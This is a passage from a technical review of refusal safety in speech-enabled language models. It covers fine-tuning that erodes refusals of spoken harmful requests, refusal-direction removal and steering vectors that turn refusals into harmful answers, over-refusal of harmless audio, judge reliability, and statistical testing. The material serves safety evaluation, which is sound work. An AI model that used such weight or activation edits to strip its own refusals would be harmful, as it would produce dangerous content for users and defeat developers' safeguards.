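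All the harmful requests also came from a single Google text-to-speech system. An exploratory experiment suggests that the sound of the training recordings strongly affects the rate. Training on the original recordings had raised Kimi-Audio's rate to 87.12%, but the rate was only 0.96% when café noise was added to those recordings and 18.46% when traffic noise was added. The models trained on noisy speech might still fail on noisy harmful requests, which the team didn't test.

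### Damage that shows only with audio

Roh and colleagues report no results on typed harmful requests, even for the models they trained on text. Their experiment therefore can't distinguish general damage to refusals from damage that appears only when the request is spoken.

This is unfortunate because their models already accepted speech before the extra training, so all four combinations of model and input were available. Let *b*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>0</sub> be the harmful-answer rates on typed and spoken requests before training, and *b*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> the rates afterwards. The extra damage with audio is

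(*c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>0</sub>) − (*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>0</sub>).

Audio Flamingo 3's rate on spoken requests rose by 12.50 points after audio training. The damage was equally large for both kinds of input if its rate on typed requests rose by the same amount, and entirely specific to audio if that rate didn't change.

Developers can use the same design when they first convert a text model. They would train the encoder and projector with the backbone frozen, save the result, and then train the backbone with the audio parts frozen. The saved model is the original text model with a way to receive speech, so it provides the fourth measurement that a cascade only approximates. Here is an invented example:

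| Invented data | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Saved model, backbone unchanged | 4% | 9% |
| Final model, backbone trained | 6% | 30% |

The usual three measurements give an adaptation loss of 2 points and a speech-input loss of 24. Only 5 of those 24 points existed before the backbone changed. Training the backbone caused the other 19, even though they appear only with speech, so the developer should protect the backbone. A developer who had only the usual measurements might conclude that the backbone was almost undamaged and try to improve the projector instead.

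This design works only if the saved model understands speech reasonably well. Otherwise, it may give few harmful answers to spoken requests because it misunderstands them, and some of the later rise in harmful answers may reflect better understanding.

If the adapted model is already trained, a tester can restore the backbone's original weights and keep the trained encoder and projector. When the change is a separate LoRA correction, the tester can do this by switching the correction off. The projector may have learned to work with the changed backbone, though, so the tester has to check that the restored model still understands the requests.

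### Does the model still recognise harm?

Roh and colleagues conclude that the models they trained still detected harmful content but stopped refusing it. Their evidence is indirect because, unlike Han and colleagues, they didn't ask the models whether each request could cause harm.

The frozen encoder mainly represents sound and speech, so the backbone, whose weights have changed, has to detect that the words describe something harmful. The argument that the encoder still sends the backbone the same information does not account for this change.

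The models also kept most of their ability to solve spoken reasoning problems. The overall score rose by 0.70 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and fell by 4.00 for Audio Flamingo 3 and 5.30 for Kimi-Audio. This makes a general failure to understand speech unlikely. The scores are little evidence of whether the models can recognise harm, because the problems didn't require it.

The effect of a system prompt is better evidence. Telling the models to refuse harmful requests cut their harmful-answer rates on AdvBench from 65.58% to zero for Kimi-Audio, from 24.42% to zero for Audio Flamingo 3, and from 30.09% to 0.58% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Models that couldn't recognise harm could reach rates this low only by refusing almost everything.

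That possibility needs checking. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that one protective prompt made the ordinary Qwen2.5-Omni refuse 54.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Roh and colleagues used a different prompt and don't report how often it made their models refuse harmless requests.

#### A direction based on one answer

At each layer of the backbone, the team also computed a refusal direction, along which the activations for refused and answered requests differ. To get it, they averaged the activations for the spoken requests that the model had refused before the extra training, and subtracted the average for those it had answered. They then measured how far the activations extended along this direction before and after the extra training.

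The direction for Audio Flamingo 3 comes from comparing 480 refused requests with 40 answered ones, while the direction for Qwen2.5-Omni comes from comparing 519 refused requests with a single answered one. The Qwen2.5-Omni direction therefore reflects everything unusual about that one request, including its topic, wording and length. Averaging 40 unrelated requests would reduce such accidental differences by a factor of about six.

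The results for Qwen2.5-Omni also don't match its behaviour. At layer 26, the average fell from about 310 before training to about 37 after audio training and about 42 after text training. The paper says text training suppresses refusal more deeply, but the average was slightly lower after audio training. By this measure, the text-trained model should have been slightly safer, yet it gave harmful answers 16.35% of the time, compared with 9.42% for the audio-trained model.

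The size of the drop is also hard to interpret, because the measure fell to only 12% of its original value after audio training, yet more than 90% of the model's replies still weren't harmful. The drop matches harmfulness more closely in Audio Flamingo 3. Its average fell from about 186 to about 34 in the version with a harmful-answer rate of 20.19%, and to about 8 in the version with a rate of 32.12%. Text training on the smallest selection left the average almost unchanged.

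The measurements covered only harmful requests. Training on short factual answers might shift the activations for every kind of prompt, and measuring harmless requests as well would test this. The experiments show that training on harmless data can remove refusals of spoken requests, but they only suggest that the models still recognise the harm.

### Removing the refusal direction

Measuring a direction doesn't show that the model uses it, so Foo and Lee removed directions from the activations and checked whether refusals became less likely. They used 588 harmful spoken prompts in 14 categories. Each prompt had a harmless counterpart on a related subject, such as how to contain malware instead of how to write it.

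At each layer they tested, they calculated the average activation at the end of the prompt for harmful and harmless requests. The direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to a length of 1:

*r* = (*μ*<sub>harmful</sub> − *μ*<sub>harmless</sub>) / ‖*μ*<sub>harmful</sub> − *μ*<sub>harmless</sub>‖

To remove it from an activation vector *x*, they subtracted the part of *x* that lies along *r*:

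*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

They then rescaled the result to the original length of *x*. For example, if *x* is (3, 4) and *r* is (1, 0), the subtraction leaves (0, 4) and the rescaling gives (0, 5). They did this at every position in the prompt, usually one layer at a time.

The outcome measure was the refusal margin, which compares the probabilities of two sets of first words:

*G* = ln(probability of a refusal opening / probability of a compliant opening)

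Refusal openings include "I'm" and "Sorry", and compliant ones include "Sure" and "Here". A margin of zero means the two sets are equally likely, and a positive margin means refusal openings are more likely.

For the main results, Foo and Lee calculated the directions from ten categories and tested them on the other four. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose backbone has 28 layers:

| Where they removed directions | Change in refusal margin |
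|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

At layer 16, the removal lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25. A refusal opening had typically been more than 900 times as likely as a compliant one, and it became slightly less likely. Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02.

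Replacing the encoder's whole output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test of 16 recordings, which suggests that the audio path matters despite the tiny effect at the projector. At the projector, the meaning of a request may be spread over many vectors that each represent a fraction of a second, so removing one averaged direction could leave that meaning intact.

The experiment also examines refusals that work, so it can't locate the fault in a model that fails to refuse. For example, if a faulty projector turned "steal" into "seal", the refusal direction in the middle layers would stay inactive even though the fault was in the projector. Foo and Lee's results show that refusals of spoken requests depend on the backbone's middle and later layers, so damage to those layers could weaken these refusals.

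#### From text to audio

Foo and Lee also calculated a direction from text versions of the same prompts, which bypass the encoder and projector. Removing this text-derived direction at layer 16 while Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech-derived one. Conversely, removing the speech-derived direction while the model processed text had 73% of the effect of removing the text-derived one.

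The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. They aren't identical, but the model clearly uses much of the same information to refuse typed and spoken requests. The effect was 0.75 times as large on 47 reworded recordings, so shared wording can't fully explain it. However, all the recordings were synthetic readings of written prompts, and the model may form something like an internal transcript.

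*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* found a similar connection for concepts other than refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, shifting activations in a direction for "happy" derived from text made the model more likely to report a happy voice, even when the recording was silence or noise.

Foo and Lee calculated the text-derived direction from the backbone inside the adapted model, so the direction doesn't show whether adaptation changed how the model refuses. A tester could calculate the direction in the original text model and remove it from the adapted model during both typed and spoken requests. If removing it had much less effect than removing the adapted model's own direction, adaptation probably changed how the backbone represents refusal.

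#### Putting the signal back

Foo and Lee also recorded how far each prompt's activations extended along the layer 16 direction, removed the direction, and then added the recorded amount back. This restored 95% of the lost margin on average, while a random direction restored none.

A tester could adapt this method to LLaMA-Omni, which refuses almost no spoken requests. The tester would record the amount of the refusal direction in the model's activations for a typed request that it refuses, then insert that amount while the model processes the spoken version. If the refusal returned, the later layers could still produce refusals, and the fault would lie earlier, in the encoder, projector or first part of the backbone. If it didn't return, the result would be harder to interpret, because refusal might depend on more than one direction.

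### How far the refusal direction can be trusted

The direction may represent style as well as harm, because the harmful prompts were natural commands while the harmless ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee recalculated the direction with naturally written harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. It was still much larger than the effect at layer 8, which was −0.03.

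As another check, Foo and Lee calculated directions between groups of harmless prompts, which did not differ in harm. Removing these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most, slightly more than the 1.79 for the direction based on natural prompts. The location of the effect therefore seems better established than its size or meaning, and Foo and Lee call the direction "refusal-linked rather than harmfulness-specific".

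They also found that information can be present without mattering much. A score based on the direction at layer 8 distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but removing that direction barely changed the margin. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01. Later layers may make up for the loss of one early direction, although the layer 15 direction also has a large effect by itself.

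A change in the first word doesn't always change the reply, either. The next table covers the four models that Foo and Lee tested on unseen categories. The last column gives the share of refusals that became harmful answers after Foo and Lee removed the direction.

| | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
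| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The margins fell by broadly similar amounts, but Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio started higher. Subtracting each model's drop from its initial margin leaves Ultravox at about 5.4 and DeSTA2.5-Audio at about 2.2, so both would still favour refusal. Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral end up below zero. These results are approximate because the initial margins and the drops come from separate runs.

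Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio also have frozen backbones, which may explain why their refusals are more resistant. The choice of text model could also explain it, because both backbones are Llama 3.1 8B and neither of the other two models uses Llama. Separating these explanations would require comparing frozen and trained versions built on the same text model.

Even in Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched a judge's label for only 81% of 180 replies. Agreement was 70% after the direction was removed, when many margins were close to zero. Testers therefore need to score complete replies as well as first words.

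### Why steering seems to give the opposite result

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. According to the abstract of *SARSteer*, steering methods from text models fail "under audio input", whereas Foo and Lee found that a text-derived direction had almost its full effect on speech. These findings may not conflict, because the vectors that failed came from spoken requests and the one that usually worked came from a typed refusal.

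Lin and colleagues compared three vectors. The first was the average activation for harmless spoken requests minus the average for harmful ones. The second was the average for harmful spoken requests that the model refused minus the average for those it answered. The third was the change in activations when they added the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that" to prompts with harmful recordings. They removed the parts of this third vector that overlapped with the main variation among harmless requests, so that the model wouldn't refuse those too.

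They added the vectors at every layer while the model wrote its reply. The table gives harmful-answer rates on spoken FigStep questions, in percent.

| | No steering | Harmless minus harmful | Refused minus answered | Typed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 84.0 | 90.8 | 10.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 72.4 | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 58.8 | 52.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 | 5.2 |
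| Voxtral | 34.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 30.0 |

Lin and colleagues' harmless-minus-harmful vector made every model less safe, as expected from Foo and Lee's results. Foo and Lee used the opposite direction, harmful minus harmless, and adding it to harmless prompts raised the refusal margin by 7.24. Lin and colleagues' vector shifted the activations for harmful requests toward those for harmless ones, which made the models less likely to refuse.

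Lin and colleagues instead argue that harmful and harmless speech are too far apart in the activations for steering to work, so the vectors act like noise. Adding a random vector of the same length would test this. The steering vectors raised the harmful-answer rate of all five models, by as much as 57 points in two of them, which noise would be unlikely to do.

Their evidence for the gap is also weak. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of activations are arranged, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmful and harmless requests scored 0.67 when typed and 0.06 when spoken. But this method subtracts each set's average before comparing them, so it ignores the difference between the averages, which is what the steering vector contains.

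Lin and colleagues also cite maps of Qwen2-Audio's activations in which harmful and harmless speech are separate at every layer they show. In Yang and colleagues' map of the model's last layer, the boundary was much narrower for speech than for text. The two teams' maps are therefore inconsistent about how the model separates harmful speech from harmless speech.

#### The result that remains unexplained

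The refused-minus-answered vector is harder to reconcile with Foo and Lee's results. Adding it should encourage refusal, but doing so raised the harmful-answer rate in four of the five models. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because both teams tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral.

The prompts may partly explain this. Refused and answered requests can differ in topic, so the vector might push the model towards a subject instead of towards refusal. The number of requests in each group could also matter, but Qwen2-Audio had the worst result even though it answered about half of the questions harmfully, which should have left plenty of requests in both groups.

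The interventions also differed. Foo and Lee usually removed a direction at one layer while the model read the prompt. Lin and colleagues added vectors at every layer while the model generated its reply, which could disturb the reply in other ways. This seems to have happened with Qwen2.5-Omni. The intervention cut refusals of harmful requests from about 44% to 8%, but harmful answers rose by only ten percentage points, so many of the lost refusals must have become some other kind of reply.

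The choice of measure also matters for the typed-refusal vector. In Voxtral, the vector lowered the harmful-answer rate from 34% to 30%, but the refusal rate implied by the published scores also fell, from about 43% to 39%. The vector apparently produced more replies that were neither refusals nor harmful answers. The refusal rates are approximate because Lin and colleagues treated phrases such as "It's important to note" as signs of refusal, though harmful answers can also contain them.

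A direct test would use one model, such as Qwen2.5-Omni, and the same spoken requests for every vector. The tester would add each vector at layer 16 alone and then at every layer, do the same with random vectors for comparison, and record both the refusal margin and the full reply. This would show whether the layers, the prompts or the measure caused the disagreement.

The answer also matters for Roh and colleagues' claim that their models lost refusal but not recognition. They calculated their refusal direction the same way, subtracting the average for answered spoken requests from the average for refused ones. If adding such a vector to Qwen2.5-Omni makes it refuse less, a decline along their direction is poor evidence that the refusal mechanism has weakened.

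## Scoring refusals and estimating the two losses

Every harmful-answer rate depends on a judge, which can be a person or a program. If the judge makes more mistakes on replies to speech than on replies to text, the difference in errors looks like a speech-input loss. Even with a perfect judge, chance can hide a small loss or make one appear in a test of a few hundred prompts.

### Automatic judges

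The simplest automatic judge is a program that searches each reply for refusal phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a widely used list of 31, including "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This method takes little compute and always gives the same result, but if it counts every reply without a listed phrase as harmful, it will count off-topic replies as harmful too. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared phrase matching with the majority view of three experts on 100 replies. The two agreed on 62%, and phrase matching labeled 53.2% of the harmless replies as harmful. GPT-4, given written instructions for judging, agreed with the experts on 92% and mislabeled 4.8% of the harmless replies.

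Safety classifiers are language models trained specifically to label text. Yang, Qu and colleagues used one called Llama Guard 3. The classifier from *HarmBench* (2024), a collection of harmful requests, was trained on GPT-4's labels. It takes a request and a reply, and labels whether the reply does what the request asked. It is instructed to ignore vague or very short answers.

Testers can also have an ordinary chat model score responses against a written rubric. This makes it easy to add categories such as deflection, but the scores can depend heavily on which model is the judge. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that one jailbreak method had a success rate of 6% with a Qwen judge and 88% with a Gemma judge. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the gap doesn't come from scoring alone.

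*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. Precision is the share of flagged replies that people also labeled harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flagged.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

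The last three are small chat models, and stronger ones may do better. Still, a tester who used Qwen2.5-3B would have missed almost all the harmful replies.

When harmful replies are rare, a judge can have this kind of failure and still agree with people on most replies. In *PowerBench* (2026), a judge agreed with the human majority on whether replies were harmful in 90% of 60 cases, yet it missed all six harmful ones. Refusals are usually easier to score. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges matched the human labels for refusal on 182 and 183 of 185 replies, and for harmful compliance on 178 and 177.

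### Errors that differ between typed and spoken prompts

Suppose a judge flags a share *r* of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. If the true harmful-answer rate is *p*, the measured rate is

*m* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel when it scores a model before and after a change, provided the biases stay the same. The formula supports this when the true refusal rate does not change. When the rate does change, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *r* − *f*, so a judge with *r* = 90% and *f* = 2% would measure a 10-point loss as 8.8 points.

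Unequal error rates can produce an apparent loss when there is none. Suppose the true rate is 10% for both typed and spoken prompts and *r* is 90% for both, but *f* is 2% for typed prompts and 8% for spoken ones. The measured rates are then 10.8% and 16.2%, which gives a false speech-input loss of 5.4 points.

Errors this uneven are plausible. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the HarmBench classifier's false-positive rate was 3% on Gemini Flash's replies to text attacks and 14% on its replies to audio attacks. The adaptation loss has the same problem, because the original and adapted models may write differently. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Both figures are unusually low because the test contained only replies that another automatic judge had flagged.

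Replies that repeat the request are a likely source of uneven errors. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio often began harmful replies to speech by restating the question, with openings such as "The question is". If a model restates a request and then refuses it, a classifier may misclassify the reply because of the harmful words in the restatement. A phrase search that checks only the start of the reply would miss the refusal. Foo and Lee's refusal margin would also be unreliable for such a reply, since "The" is on neither their list of refusal openings nor their list of compliant ones.

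The tester can check for this by adding the same kind of opening to replies to typed prompts and scoring them again. In a similar test, Gao put a refusal sentence in front of harmful replies. This reversed 39% to 88% of the chat models' correct verdicts, but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's.

#### Hiding the condition

Graders shouldn't know whether a reply came from a typed or a spoken prompt, or which model wrote it. A person who expects speech to weaken refusals may score doubtful replies to spoken prompts as non-refusals, and the word "audio" in a judge model's instructions may change its scores. The human graders in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* didn't know which model or set-up had produced each reply.

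The tester can give the grader the replies in random order, each with the true text of the request and no mention of audio. Including the text matters even if the rubric doesn't refer to it. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), removing the transcript from a judge's input lowered its agreement with human grading from 94% to 90%. Some replies will still reveal the condition by mentioning a recording, so the tester can remove those words from a sample of these replies and see whether the labels change.

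People should also label a random sample of replies from each condition, with extra replies that the automatic judge flagged. After allowing for the extra replies, the tester can estimate *r* and *f* separately for each condition and correct the measured rate:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example above, this correction returns both rates to 10%. It is only as accurate as the estimates of *r* and *f*, and a small sample may contain very few harmful replies.

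### One reply or several

Greedy decoding requires only one reply per prompt, so the test needs little compute, but it can miss a loss that sampling would reveal, as in the earlier example with "I'm" and "Sure".

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four text models on 876 harmful prompts, with five runs at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls the randomness in choosing each token, and at zero the model uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts changed label at least once among refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the label based on many replies 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. Even with greedy decoding, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between runs, partly because of hardware rounding and inconsistent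 judging.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test. The better choice is usually the temperature that real users will get, with several replies per prompt. If *n* is the number of prompts and *K* the number of replies to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*,

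where *V* is the variation in risk from prompt to prompt and *W* is the average random variation between replies to the same prompt. More replies reduce only the second part, while more prompts reduce both. In Miller's example, where the prompts' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, four replies per prompt halve the variance compared with one. Even unlimited replies would reduce it by only two-thirds.

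The tester then has to choose how to combine the replies. The average over attempts estimates the chance that one reply is harmful. The at-least-once rate, which Yang and colleagues also reported, estimates the chance that a user who tries five times will get a harmful reply. It is usually higher because one harmful reply in five is enough for the question to count.

Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio answered harmfully in 28.11% of attempts on spoken questions, and at least once in five attempts for 56.67% of the questions. If every question had carried the same 28.11% risk on each attempt, about 81% would have produced at least one harmful answer. The observed share was lower because the harmful answers were concentrated in some of the questions.

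Judging errors add up across attempts in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and each question gets five harmless replies, it will flag at least one for 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of questions. The average over attempts is therefore a better basis for estimating the two losses. The at-least-once rate can be reported beside it to show how often a persistent user could get a harmful reply.

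A model's reasoning mode also has to stay the same. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was 75% harmful and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. On questions about self-interest, the harmful training lowered the share of acceptable answers by 1.2 points with reasoning on and 30.4 points with it off. Reasoning might also hide damage to refusals, although these questions weren't harmful requests, so testers should measure adaptation loss in both modes.

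### Harmless prompts in every condition

A model that refuses every prompt or understands none of them has a harmful-answer rate of zero. To detect either problem, the tester can give harmless prompts to the original model as typed text and to the adapted model as both typed text and speech. The judge should record whether the model refused each prompt, carried it out or did neither.

Foo and Lee applied a check of this kind to the five models they analysed. To pass, a model had to refuse at least 70% of harmful spoken prompts and answer at least 80% of harmless ones. Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral failed because they refused only 68% and 60% of the harmful prompts. Foo and Lee still reported results for both models but marked them as having failed.

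Harmless prompts need a judge that detects refusals. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless replies in one test set, largely because it misjudged replies to harmless prompts.

#### How often speech models refuse harmless requests

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, in twelve speech models. Each clip pairs a spoken line that sounds harmful on its own with background sounds that make it innocent, such as those of an emergency response. Fifty background scenes with ten lines each give 500 basic clips, and variations in the speaker's gender, emotion and speed bring the total to 3,000. In a check of 50 clips, people judged 92.0% of the lines harmful on their own and 95.3% of the full clips harmless.

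Average over-refusal ranged from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The team also played the lines without the background, which made them harmful requests, and combined the two refusal rates into one score. Judging by that score, both models refused about 83% of the harmful versions. They would have looked equally safe in a test with only harmful requests, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused the harmless clips almost four times as often as Qwen2-Audio.

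Some of the over-refusal may have occurred because the models processed the audio poorly. The judge counted statements of inability, such as "I don't have access", as refusals, so a model that couldn't process the clip might appear too cautious. Over-refusal also fell in every model when the team described the background sounds in writing, which suggests that the models often missed or ignored them.

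The temperature and the choice of judge made little difference to the averages. Qwen2-Audio's over-refusal rate stayed between 17.2% and 19.2% at six temperatures, and replacing the judge changed MiMo-Audio's rate by at most 1.4 points. Responses to individual clips could still have switched between refusal and answer, as they did for Larsen's prompts. The system prompt mattered much more. Telling the models to follow strict ethical guidelines generally gave the highest refusal rates, up to 100%, even though the clips were harmless.

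*AOR-Bench* has no typed version of its clips, so it can't be used to measure how much speech itself adds to over-refusal. To measure that, a tester needs harmless requests whose meaning doesn't depend on sound, such as the question about "killing" a computer process.

### A full example with 300 prompts

In this invented example, a tester gives 300 harmful prompts to the original model in typed form, and to the adapted model in typed form and in four voices. Each model replies once to each version it receives, so there are 300 replies from the original model and 1,500 from the adapted model, 300 to typed prompts and 1,200 to spoken ones. The table groups the prompts by which models answered the typed version harmfully, and by how many of the four voices got a harmful answer.

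| Invented data: harmful answer when typed | Prompts | 0 voices | 1 voice | 2 voices | 3 voices | 4 voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 274 | 222 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Original only | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adapted only | 14 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both models | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The original model answered 12 typed prompts harmfully, so *a* is 4.0%. The adapted model answered 20 harmfully, so *b* is 6.7%. Of the 1,200 spoken replies, 168 were harmful, so *c* is 14.0%. The adaptation loss is 2.7 points, the speech-input loss is 7.3 points and the total loss is 10.0 points.

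The harmful-answer rates were 11%, 12% and 13% for the first three voices and 20% for the fourth, so the speech-input loss ranged from 4.3 to 13.3 points.

#### McNemar's test on the typed results

Both models received the same typed prompts, so the tester can compare them prompt by prompt. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the models differed. Here the original alone gave a harmful answer to 6 and the adapted model alone to 14. If adaptation had no effect on the overall rate, each of these 20 prompts would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

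*z* = (14 − 6) / √(14 + 6) = 1.79.

This corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.074. If adaptation had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. The adaptation loss is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The exact version of the McNemar test adds up coin-toss probabilities and gives a *p*-value of 0.115. The mid-*p* version subtracts the probability of the observed split and gives 0.078. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. They recommend against the exact version because it misses too many real differences. The mid-*p* version's false-alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5%, while the simple formula's rate often did, but only slightly.

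#### Resampling whole prompts

The spoken results need a different method because the four spoken replies to each prompt aren't independent. A prompt that gets a harmful answer in one voice is more likely to get one in another. Treating the 300 prompts as the independent units gives *c* a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 1.7 points, while treating all 1,200 replies as independent would understate it as 1.0. Miller found that a similar correction tripled the standard error in one reading test with several questions about each passage.

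Resampling handles this by keeping everything about a prompt together:

1. Draw 300 prompts at random from the original 300, allowing repeats.
2. For each prompt drawn, include both typed results and all four spoken results.
3. Calculate the two losses and their total.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each loss.

With 300 prompts, that range is close to the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

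| Invented data, in points | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation loss | 2.7 | 1.5 | −0.2 to 5.6 |
| Speech-input loss | 7.3 | 1.5 | 4.4 to 10.3 |
| Total loss | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6.7 to 13.3 |

If the collection includes several rewordings of one request, the tester should resample them as a group too. The intervals apply only to these four voices. To estimate the loss for speakers in general, the tester would need many more voices and would have to resample the voices as well as the requests.

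#### The two estimates are linked

Any error in *b*, including random error, raises the estimate of one loss and lowers the other, so the two estimates are negatively correlated. In this example, the correlation is −0.36.

This matters when the tester asks which loss is larger. The speech-input loss exceeds the adaptation loss by 4.7 points, but the data don't quite settle the question. Resampling both losses together gives a 95% interval for the difference of −0.2 to 9.5 points, which includes zero. Treating the losses as independent gives 0.5 to 8.8, which would suggest that speech input is the bigger problem. The speech-input loss is clearly above zero and the adaptation loss isn't, but that doesn't prove that the speech-input loss is larger.

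### Testing whether refusals were preserved

The adapted model may refuse less often than the original, even though the measured adaptation loss was not significant. The interval includes a loss of 5.6 points, which would more than double the original model's harmful-answer rate of 4%. A small test can miss even larger losses. Kaplan's Qwen model refused 87.1% of harmful requests before training on correct medical advice and 78.6% afterwards. The test used only 35 requests, so this 8.5-point drop was within the noise, and the test could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

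To show that a loss is small, the tester needs an equivalence test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The tester uses one test to check whether the data rule out a true difference above the margin, and the other to check whether they rule out one below minus the margin. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the results are equivalent within that margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and the margin.

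Suppose the tester had chosen a margin of three points before running the models. The 90% interval for the adaptation loss, 0.2 to 5.1 points, extends beyond that margin, so the tester can't claim that refusals were preserved. If the 20 prompts on which the models differed had split evenly, the estimated loss would be zero and the 90% interval would run from −2.5 to 2.5 points. McNemar's test would be non-significant in both cases, but only the even split would show equivalence.

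The margin should reflect what the developer would accept. Even a three-point margin would allow the original model's rate to rise from 4% to 7%. A tester worried only about a loss only has to check that the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

The tester should also work out in advance how many prompts this requires. If the true adaptation loss is zero and the models differ on 6.7% of prompts, as they did here, the tester needs about 635 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within three points. Halving the margin to 1.5 points quadruples that to about 2,540. Adding more voices wouldn't help, because the adaptation loss depends only on typed prompts.
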